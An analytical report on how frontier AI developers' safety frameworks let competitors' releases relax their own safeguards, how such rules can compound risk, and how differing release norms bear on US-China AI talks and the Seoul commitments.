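- If Anthropic has a clear lead with a "highly capable" model, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has the lead.
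- If every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety case, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall efforts to reduce risk, and delay until it can.
- If one competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a "significant effort" to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

A model is "highly capable" if it could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed, probably because AI is doing the research. The two promises to delay therefore don't apply to a model that is very good at hacking but meets neither condition.

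OpenAI sets a strict requirement but may loosen it when a rival is careless. Anthropic firmly commits to delay only when it is ahead or its rivals are careful. This commitment doesn't cover the situation one would expect in a close race, where several companies have similar models and at least one has weak safeguards. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in that situation, but does not commit to it.

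If Anthropic thinks the industry's models pose a high absolute risk and goes ahead partly because its own contribution to that risk is small, it commits to comparing its models and safeguards with competitors' in its next Risk Report and describing how the comparison affected its decision. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve these reports. If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve the report.

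### Google DeepMind and Meta

In February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It removed this line in September 2025, in the third version of its framework, announced by Flynn, King and Dragan (2025). That version still allows weaker protection against theft of a model's weights if the model lacks "capabilities meaningfully different from other publicly available models that have weaker security". Zhu, who compared successive versions of safety frameworks, notes that it also lets a comparison with competitors inform release decisions.

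In Meta's February 2025 framework, a model's danger level depends on whether it would "uniquely enable" a harmful scenario. The level is "critical" only if the scenario would not occur without "this particular model". A competitor's release could therefore lower the danger level of Meta's model, so Meta would not need a separate clause allowing it to relax its safeguards.

| Framework | Trigger | Who decides | What may be relaxed | What the company must announce |
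|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival's "high" or "critical" system lacks comparable safeguards | Leadership, on the advice of a safety group | Safeguards for that capability, but not down to the rival's level | The change, with evidence that OpenAI remains stricter |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Anthropic has no clear lead, and some rivals lack a strong safety case | Chief executive and scaling officer, plus board and trust if the comparison is important | The promise to delay | The comparison and its role in the decision |
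| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Similar public models have weaker security | An "appropriate governance function" | Security level | Not specified in the clause |
| Meta, February 2025 | Other models already make the same harm possible | Not specified in the definition | The danger rating and the measures tied to it | Not specified in the definition |

Google DeepMind and Meta both revised their frameworks in 2026, so their current wording may differ. Microsoft and Amazon make vaguer comparisons. Microsoft considers what a model adds to other tools, including open-weight models, and Amazon considers what a model adds to "publicly available research or existing tools".

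According to Williams and colleagues, the EU's code of practice appears to allow a developer to compare its security with that of open models, but it is less clear whether the same applies to safeguards against misuse.

### Whether anyone has used a clause

Use of OpenAI's clause should be the easiest to detect, because OpenAI has to acknowledge it. The obvious release to check is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI rated "critical" for cybersecurity and released in September 2026. The rating alone does not show that OpenAI used the clause, since the framework also permits the release of a critical model with sufficient safeguards. But the April 2025 version required OpenAI to halt development of such a model until it had specified those safeguards. OpenAI (2026) wrote in May that this framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

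Anthropic wrote in its July policy that the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses while others continue without strong safeguards, had not yet arisen. Its August Risk Report covers both absolute and marginal risk, according to a review by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic could have estimated marginal risk without relying on the estimate, and explicit approval by the board and the trust would be a better sign that it did rely on it. Google DeepMind and Meta could probably make such comparisons internally without outsiders noticing, so a lack of announcements is weak evidence that nobody has used these provisions.

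### The developers' case

Anthropic mainly argues that the danger to society depends on what all developers do together. It writes that if a careful company stops and others continue, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. According to Semafor, an Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". OpenAI argues more narrowly that its own safeguards can reduce risk only so far if another company releases a model carelessly.

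If a rival's unfiltered model would help 100 criminals carry out cyberattacks, OpenAI could refuse all 100 and there would still be 100 attacks. OpenAI's filters would still block some harmless requests and cost money to run. Williams and colleagues suspect that companies also worry that strict safeguards would put them at a competitive disadvantage, though none gives this reason in its framework.

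A written condition also has an advantage over an absolute promise that a company abandons under pressure, because customers and regulators can read in advance when OpenAI might relax its safeguards and can ask whether it met its own conditions. But this advantage depends on precise conditions, and OpenAI does not define a "meaningful" increase in risk.

### What a developer would need to know

To use such a clause properly, a developer needs to know how capable its rival's model is. Capability is hard to judge even for a developer's own model. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections in 2025, it had not yet determined whether the model had definitely passed the threshold that required them. Public claims about a rival's model may be incomplete or exaggerated. Assessing the model is easier if its weights are open, since anyone can test it directly.

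The developer also has to judge the rival's safeguards, some of which may be secret or invisible in the model's answers. Williams and colleagues point out that a developer that overestimates a rival's abilities or underestimates its safeguards could wrongly conclude that it can relax its own safeguards. A developer that wants to release a product has little incentive to look for such errors.

Even with perfect information, the argument about the 100 criminals works only if all of them would really use the other model. If 30 of them lack the hardware or skill to run it, removing the filters from an easy hosted service allows 30 more attacks. Two slightly different models may also be more dangerous together than either is alone. Accidents are an even clearer exception, because a chatbot that gives bad medical advice harms its own users whatever another company's chatbot does, so harm increases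 as more people use poorly protected models.

Williams and colleagues note that this reasoning would sound strange in aviation, where an airline could hardly ask to lower its standards because a competitor had killed more passengers. A closer precedent is research on dangerous viruses, where one more laboratory may add little risk if many already work with the same virus, but those laboratories are strictly regulated. European transport regulation also compares new systems with existing ones, but it uses the comparison to set a minimum standard, requiring a new system to be at least as safe overall as the current state of the art.

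### How small increases add up

Developers can also raise the total risk a great deal without any of them breaking its own rule. Suppose five developers each accept an increase of less than 5 units over the risk from existing models. The first releases a model that adds 4 units. The second counts those 4 units as existing risk and adds another 4. If the other three do the same, the total rises by 20 units.

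A fixed reference point would prevent this. If all five developers measured the total increase since the start and stopped before it reached 5, the second would have to strengthen its safeguards or wait, because its release would bring the increase to 8. That would be hard on the second developer, whose model is no more dangerous than the first one's, and somebody would have to decide which developers could use the allowed increase. This is a reason to want a regulator, or at least an agreement between companies.

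The example assumes that the risks from each model add together. If all five models gave the same criminals the same help, the second and later releases might add almost no risk, and the developers' argument would be right. Whether it is right therefore depends largely on how much the risks overlap, which probably differs between hacking, biological weapons and accidents.

Safeguards can also fall suddenly. Suppose four companies have safeguards that score 80 points and a fifth releases a similar model with safeguards that score 20. Under a rule like OpenAI's, the four could each drop to 21 and still be more protective than the fifth, provided each judged that its own change made little difference. OpenAI included the requirement to stay more protective to avoid what it calls a race to the bottom, but the requirement only stops a company from matching or undercutting the least careful developer.

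### The unilateralist's curse

A competitor clause takes effect only after someone has been careless, which is quite likely when there are many developers. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call the underlying problem the unilateralist's curse. It arises when several well-meaning people can each take an action alone, and each has to estimate whether it would do more good than harm. If everyone acts on their own estimate, the person who most overestimates the benefits decides for the whole group.

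Suppose a model is too dangerous to release and each of *n* developers independently has a probability *p* of wrongly releasing it. One developer holds it back with probability 1 − *p*, and all of them do so with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance that at least one releases it is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If ten developers each have an independent 5 percent chance of error, the chance that at least one errs is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 percent. With 20 developers, it is about 64 percent.

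If a release required a majority of the ten developers to agree, the chance of a wrong release would fall to about 3 in a million. Requiring all ten to agree would lower it further, but would let any one of them block a safe model. If each had a 5 percent chance of wrongly objecting, at least one would block a safe release 40 percent of the time.

In practice, developers' mistakes are not independent, because they use many of the same public tests. A test that misses a danger can mislead several developers at once. In the extreme case where ten developers all rely entirely on one test that is wrong 5 percent of the time, the chance of at least one wrong release is only 5 percent, but all ten make the mistake together.

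Competitor clauses make it easier for developers to follow another developer's mistaken release. They don't change the 40 percent chance of a first mistake if developers decide without regard to what others might do. The expected number of mistaken releases is 0.5 if decisions are independent, but it would be about 1.5 if each of the other nine developers had a 30 percent chance of following a first mistake. A developer may also act earlier because it expects a rival to release soon, which would raise the chance of a first mistake too.

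Developers also differ in how careful they are. If nine developers each have a 1 percent chance of error and a tenth has a 30 percent chance, the chance of at least one wrong release is 36 percent. If the nine never made an error, it would still be 30 percent. This supports Anthropic's point that one company's restraint cannot make the industry safe, but it is a better argument for rules that bind the tenth developer than for letting the other nine be less careful.

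### Changes in what the frameworks promise

Judging risk by comparison with rivals would be less of a problem if companies also set an absolute limit on it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a way to measure them.

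Overall scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. A company that adopted the best practice among the 12 on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, which suggests that known methods could make up much of the shortfall. The criteria are demanding for such a young industry, and the scores measure written commitments, not how well companies carry them out. Anthropic's score predates version 3.0 of its policy.

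Stelling and colleagues warned that comparisons with competitors could let companies weaken their standards together. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reported that the Future of Life Institute's reviewers concluded in 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause, which the reviewers called "moving the goalposts".

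Outsiders can easily miss such changes. Zhu's study covers 12 pairs of consecutive versions from seven developers. For four of the pairs, all from xAI, the company did not say what had changed. For the other eight, the developers did not clearly identify 252 of 392 material changes (64 percent), including 118 (30 percent of the total) that they did not mention even in general terms.

OpenAI disclosed its competitor clause in a 12-item changelog, and Anthropic explained at length why it had dropped its promise to pause. Smaller changes were easier to miss. OpenAI did not list a new footnote under which versions derived from a model below the "high" level would ordinarily need no extra safety measures. Google DeepMind removed the figure "2x" from a threshold for AI-accelerated research while announcing that it had "sharpened" its danger levels. A company comparing its safeguards with a rival's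 therefore cannot rely on the rival's own summary of its policy.

Zhu's finding that 75 percent of changes weakened or removed a commitment leaves out 173 new commitments. Including them lowers the share to 48 percent. Zhu also counted changes that strengthened a commitment in one way and weakened it in another as weakening. Without these mixed cases, the original figure falls from 75 to 70 percent.

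Anthropic's Claude did most of the coding, and other runs and versions of Claude did the reliability checks, although Anthropic's own policy is part of the sample. On the hardest question, whether an account had fully or only partly announced a change, two further Claude models agreed with the final codes less often than the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. In the sample used for this comparison, Zhu's codes put the share of changes not clearly identified at 58 percent, while the two models' codes put it at 52 and 55 percent, so the disagreement affects the exact figure more than the general finding.

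The share also depends on how finely a framework is divided, falling from 64 percent when counted by commitment to 49 percent when counted by section. The main figure excludes five Anthropic revisions with marked-up copies, so it probably makes Anthropic look less open than it was. Nobody has measured other industries in the same way, so it's unclear whether 64 percent is unusually high.

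## Whether different release norms hinder international agreement

Anthropic and OpenAI would have less reason to make their safeguards depend on rivals if every developer had accepted the same limits. Developers have come closest to a shared norm with the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary promises that 16 companies and institutes made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Since then, companies have still released similar models in very different ways. Their governments have begun to discuss AI risks again, and it is not obvious that the companies' differences make an agreement harder to reach.

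### The promises made at Seoul

In the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each signatory promised to assess the severe risks of its frontier models, including before release, and to set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable. It would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below those thresholds. It also promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France in February 2025. If publishing details would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets, it could share them with trusted parties instead, such as its home government.

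Nine of the signatories were American. TechRepublic's *AI Seoul Summit* lists the others: Cohere from Canada, Mistral from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Z.ai (then Zhipu) from China. Signatories are supposed to set their thresholds with advice from their home governments where appropriate. The Technology Innovation Institute is state-owned, so the government advising it would also be its owner. More organisations had joined by 7 February 2025, according to the UK government's page on the commitments.

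The promises require developers to protect unreleased weights from theft, but they contain no rule on when a developer may publish weights. Each signatory sets its own thresholds, so one could publish a model that another would withhold, and both would be keeping the promises. The promises also apply only to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so an open-weight model a few months behind the frontier could fall outside them, even if it was as capable as a model that another company had recently considered too dangerous to release.

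### Compliance with the Seoul promises

The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog, checked the 16 signatories against the deadline of 10 February 2025 and judged that most, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had not fully kept the promise. This standard is strict, because a company with an incomplete framework fails it just like a company with none. Meta, for example, published a framework that month but was still counted as falling short.

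The tracker found no evidence that Z.ai had kept its promises, and the company had still not published a framework in the summer of 2026. The delay of GLM-5.3 showed that a developer can take a precaution without having written the document it promised, but outsiders then have no threshold for judging it.

The signatories also promised to explain publicly when and why their approaches changed. Zhu found unannounced changes in revised frameworks, which suggests that even some companies that published a framework on time have kept this promise poorly.

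### The Chinese industry's commitments

Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Baidu, signed their own Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments in December 2024. Of these, only Z.ai had also signed the Seoul commitments. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, found some identical wording in the two texts and thought the Seoul commitments had probably inspired the Chinese ones.

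| | Seoul, May 2024 | China, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| First signatories | 16, one of them Chinese | 17, all Chinese |
| Organiser | British and South Korean governments | Industry alliance under the guidance of China's industry ministry |
| Simulated attacks on models | Yes | Yes |
| Limits on severe risk | Thresholds, with no release if a model stays above them | No red lines |
| Open models | No specific rule | Appropriate safety measures for open-source projects |
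| Data and infrastructure security | Protection of unreleased weights | More comprehensive requirements |

Singer suggests that red lines may have looked too restrictive when the Chinese government wanted to show that it welcomed AI. The state's backing gives the Chinese pledge some weight, because earlier pledges from the same alliance preceded binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. So far, this pledge has not led to mandatory tests for catastrophic risks.

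The Chinese signatories promised to "conduct safety assessments before models and services are made public", as Zhang and colleagues translate it. An updated version of the pledge in July 2025 added the risk of abuse in "frontier fields", and five more companies signed it. The update was announced at a meeting of the China AI Safety and Development Association, which China had launched that February. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the association as China's self-declared counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes.

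Outsiders cannot tell how many Chinese companies keep the promise to test, since a company can test without publishing anything. The promise of transparency is easier to check, and the SemiAnalysis count suggests it has had little effect. Singer hoped companies could build a consensus on safety while their governments made no progress. The companies made similar promises, but the results they published remained very different.

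### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The American and Chinese governments held formal talks on AI risks in May 2024 and agreed later that year that humans must keep control over nuclear weapons. The talks then stopped for two years. When Trump visited China in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to start a new dialogue, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue was meant to stop powerful models from spreading to non-state actors. The presidents gave AI little attention, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*.

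The US and China held their first round of dialogue on AI in September as part of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At a summit in Washington later that month, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) reports that the White House did not say when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it, or what each side would have to share. The channel might cover an AI agent that breaks into a foreign company's computers, or perhaps only one that disrupts a power grid.

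Trump also said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, he put the American lead at a year or more and did not want to share technology that could reduce it.

The plans expanded in November. Bessent expected the two governments to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This part of the dialogue is closest to release norms, though exchanging test methods would not oblige anyone to act on a bad result.

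Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved when AI makes military decisions. China's official account was more general, saying that Xi had called for AI to remain under human control. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes both. The next day, Trump announced that the two countries would adopt "joint guardrails". He did not explain what they would contain, when they would take effect or how they would apply, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The governments had scheduled the next round of the dialogue for 27 November, as United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reports.

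### The Shenzhen declaration and China's new organisation

The Shenzhen meeting coincided with the summit of APEC, a forum of 21 Pacific economies that includes both countries. China chaired the summit, and observers had expected it to promote AI regulation. ABC Color's *Seguridad energética o cadenas de suministro, las claves de la cumbre* (2026) reports that the leaders' declaration only praises APEC's efforts to advance discussion of the subject. The declaration supports an APEC programme on AI for 2026 to 2030 and mentions illegal uses of AI, according to Profile's *Декларация саммита АТЭС не упоминает украинский конфликт и ситуацию вокруг Ирана* (2026). City News Service's *APEC Leaders Adopt Shenzhen Outlook on Trade Digitalization, Supply Chains, AI* (2026) calls the declaration a roadmap that covers AI governance, but APEC's decisions are not binding.

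China has also launched the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, says some people in American policy circles see the new organisation as a response to Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on AI supply chains. The centre thinks the Chinese and American governments increasingly recognise AI safety as a strategic issue but trust each other less.

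China wants the United Nations to have the central role in governing AI, as its foreign ministry repeated in Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026). US and Chinese policy statements differ on that role, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025). This dispute over who should make the rules would remain even if every company released its models the same way.

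### Whether anyone can verify restraint

Different release norms could hinder an agreement if neither side can check that the other is holding back dangerous models, or if a single open release makes everyone else's restraint ineffective.

How easily outsiders can check a promise depends on what the developer promised. If a company promises not to publish a model's weights and then publishes them, everyone can see it. A promise to test before release is harder to verify unless the company publishes the results or gives inspectors access. A promise not to train a dangerous model, or not to use one internally, is even harder to verify, because outsiders see very little of what happens inside a company in either country.

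Open weights make some of this checking easier for foreign governments. The American government could download GLM-5.2 and measure its hacking ability, but a Chinese institute would have needed Anthropic's cooperation to test Mythos Preview. Anthropic kept that model on company servers, as American developers commonly do with their strongest models.

Few countries can verify much yet. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report by Chinese and foreign experts, assessed how well 24 countries had prepared for the risks of advanced AI. Most had suitable institutions but were weaker at testing models and checking compliance. Fewer than 30 percent (at most seven countries) had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. The share was also below 30 percent for a measure that included the governance of open-source models.

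Better evidence supports the worry about a single open release. Within five months, GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview on one test of writing exploits. When American companies hold back a model like Mythos Preview on their own, they probably give defenders months to prepare rather than years.

But an agreement with China is also more valuable because American restraint works less well without Chinese participation. A government might conclude from the same evidence either that it should seek an agreement or that it should not bother with restraint.

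The claim that differences in release practices have held up the talks is an inference. After the 2024 talks, some Americans doubted that China would control the risks to the same standard, and American companies worried about competing under stricter rules, according to Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy. Most Chinese experts cared more about export controls and their country's right to develop AI. Some thought China was already ahead on regulation because it required safety assessments and the United States had no comparable federal law, so each side could see the other as less strict.

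The obstacles on the public record in 2026 also mostly concern power. When Trump refused to slow down, he cited the American lead, not open weights or missing safety reports. Release norms could become a more serious obstacle if the negotiators take up Bessent's aim of keeping powerful models from non-state actors, because anyone, including a criminal group, can download published weights.

### Agreement on narrower matters

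The two governments agreed on the incident channel about four weeks after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights. They also agreed on human involvement in military decisions, at least by Bessent's account, but announced no way to verify it. Different release norms and weak verification did not prevent these agreements, which is good evidence that governments can agree on narrow matters first, though they give up little by signing an agreement that nobody can check.

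Several Chinese experts favour this approach. AI Safety in China quotes Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, who calls a sweeping cooperation framework unrealistic. She recommends exchanges on how to evaluate models, joint or parallel exercises, common terminology and a way to communicate about incidents. One of her reasons is that a government could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. None of her proposals requires a company to publish or withhold model weights.

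Researchers in the two countries also share some methods, as Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests showed. A comparison of more than 40 American and Chinese policy and corporate governance documents found overlapping concerns about unreliable systems and about how little users can see of how AI works. Its researchers set out to find promising subjects for dialogue, so they concentrated on common ground. The overlap shows only that both sides write about similar problems, and a company that shares a concern about reliability can still publish a model without any safety results.

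The World Internet Conference report goes further and proposes comparable safety evaluations, commitments whose implementation others can check, joint responses to incidents and better governance of open models. Its contributors include European researchers and people from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Tencent and MiniMax, but nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta. The report does not represent any government's position, so it is evidence of what experts can accept but not of what the US or Chinese government would sign.

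Different release norms could still complicate the details of a narrow agreement. Like the American state laws, a rule that developers must report the incidents they discover would require much more of a company that hosts its model than of one that published the weights. For shared tests, the two sides would have to agree on whether to leave a hosted model's filters on.

Cai Cuihong of Fudan University favours exchanging incident reports and evaluation methods, but warns against using AI security as an all-purpose reason to restrict open-source models, cloud services or scientific exchange. She also says China would not accept risk assessments that the United States alone had defined. These are one expert's views rather than official policy, but they are the clearest sign of what China might not support. They suggest that an agreement on reporting incidents would be much easier to reach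 than one on when companies may publish weights.

### Rivalry as a cause of different norms

The causation could also run the other way, with rivalry between the countries leading their companies to release models differently. The best evidence comes from the PanGu-α team and the BAAI expert, who cited American limits on access as a reason to build or release Chinese models.

The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 probably made open weights more attractive to customers outside the United States as a secure supply. A company in Canada or Japan could lose a hosted American model in an afternoon because of an order from Washington, but no government could switch off a copy of GLM-5.2 on the company's own servers. The release of GLM-5.2 four days after the suspension does not prove this effect, because Z.ai could not have developed the model in response so quickly, and DeepSeek had been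 publishing the weights of leading models long before. Evidence that customers switched because of the suspension would be more convincing.

Rivalry between countries cannot fully explain why developers' release choices differ. In the United States, OpenAI and the two Brown University students made opposite choices about GPT-2, and in China, Alibaba has kept some of its best models closed while DeepSeek publishes its own. Rivalry can also encourage either openness or restriction. It gives Chinese companies a reason to publish weights to win users abroad, but China's draft export controls might restrict some of those releases for national advantage.

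It has even made the two governments' policies more alike. Just Security argues that both now promote the use of AI at home, support AI exports and open-source development, and try to manage risks without constraining the industry. If that is right, companies differ more sharply over releases than the two governments do, and a treaty would not need to reconcile a country that favors open release with one that favors closed release.

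If rivalry is the main cause, common release norms would do little to bring about an agreement, because the mistrust would remain. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations argues that Beijing will not negotiate on AI safety in good faith, and recommends narrow talks combined with the greatest possible pressure through export controls. That pressure might persuade China to make concessions, but it could also widen the difference in release norms if American restrictions encourage Chinese developers to publish weights, as the BAAI expert's reasoning suggests.

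### How long a lead lasts

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that America's lead over China limits how much democracies can slow AI development. If they slow by more, he writes in an essay that Qian quotes, Chinese projects that have not slowed "will pull ahead". He therefore wants to keep the lead as large as possible, to give democracies room to slow down.

The argument is easy to put in numbers. Suppose the United States is *L* months ahead and slows to a fraction *s* of its normal speed, while China continues at a fraction *f* of the same normal speed. As long as *f* is greater than *s*, the lead runs out after

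*L* / (*f* − *s*) months.

If the United States had a six-month lead and slowed to half speed while China did not slow down, the lead would last 12 months. With Trump's estimate of a 12-to-18-month lead, it would last two to three years. With AISI's estimate of four to seven months, which covers only hacking by open-weight models, it would last 8 to 14 months.

The result depends heavily on *f*. Chinese developers might slow down too if they had fewer new American models to learn from. If their speed fell to three quarters of normal, the six-month lead would last 24 months instead of 12. If China agreed to slow down as much as the United States, *f* would equal *s* and the lead would not shrink. Amodei's limit therefore supports an agreement with China as much as it supports a larger lead, provided that each side can tell whether the other has slowed down.

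Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at GovAI, replies that nobody has said how large the lead would need to be. When she asked people in Washington, she got no clear answer. She thinks the implicit answer in American policy is that a larger lead is always better. No lead can ever be large enough by that standard, so "get ahead first" becomes a permanent argument against slowing down.

Qian also questions the usual reasons for expecting China to catch up, given that its models keep scoring months behind. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but electricity cannot replace the advanced chips that its developers lack. Its advantage in talent is doubtful, since 87 of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 were still at one in 2025. China's large supply of data also helps less than people assume, because developers in both countries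 train largely on the same, mostly Western, internet.

This is a good answer to the fear that China has a hidden advantage, but it does not refute Amodei's arithmetic. A rival that is six months behind and does not slow down will still catch up with a leader that pauses for six months, whatever the rival's supply of electricity. Qian's stronger point is that a lead can justify a slowdown only if someone states in advance how much of the lead they are willing to give up. Trump's remarks in September support her point, because he treated a lead of at least a year as a reason not to slow down.

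Qian's argument also suggests that Chinese open releases could make an agreement harder to reach by making American officials less willing to slow down. She counts the wide use of Chinese open-weight models among the things that make Americans feel they are losing, even when the gap in ability has not changed. Sandia National Laboratories similarly wrote that the release of DeepSeek-R1 had intensified talk of an AI arms race, but R1 was also very capable, so nobody can say how much of the reaction came from its open weights.
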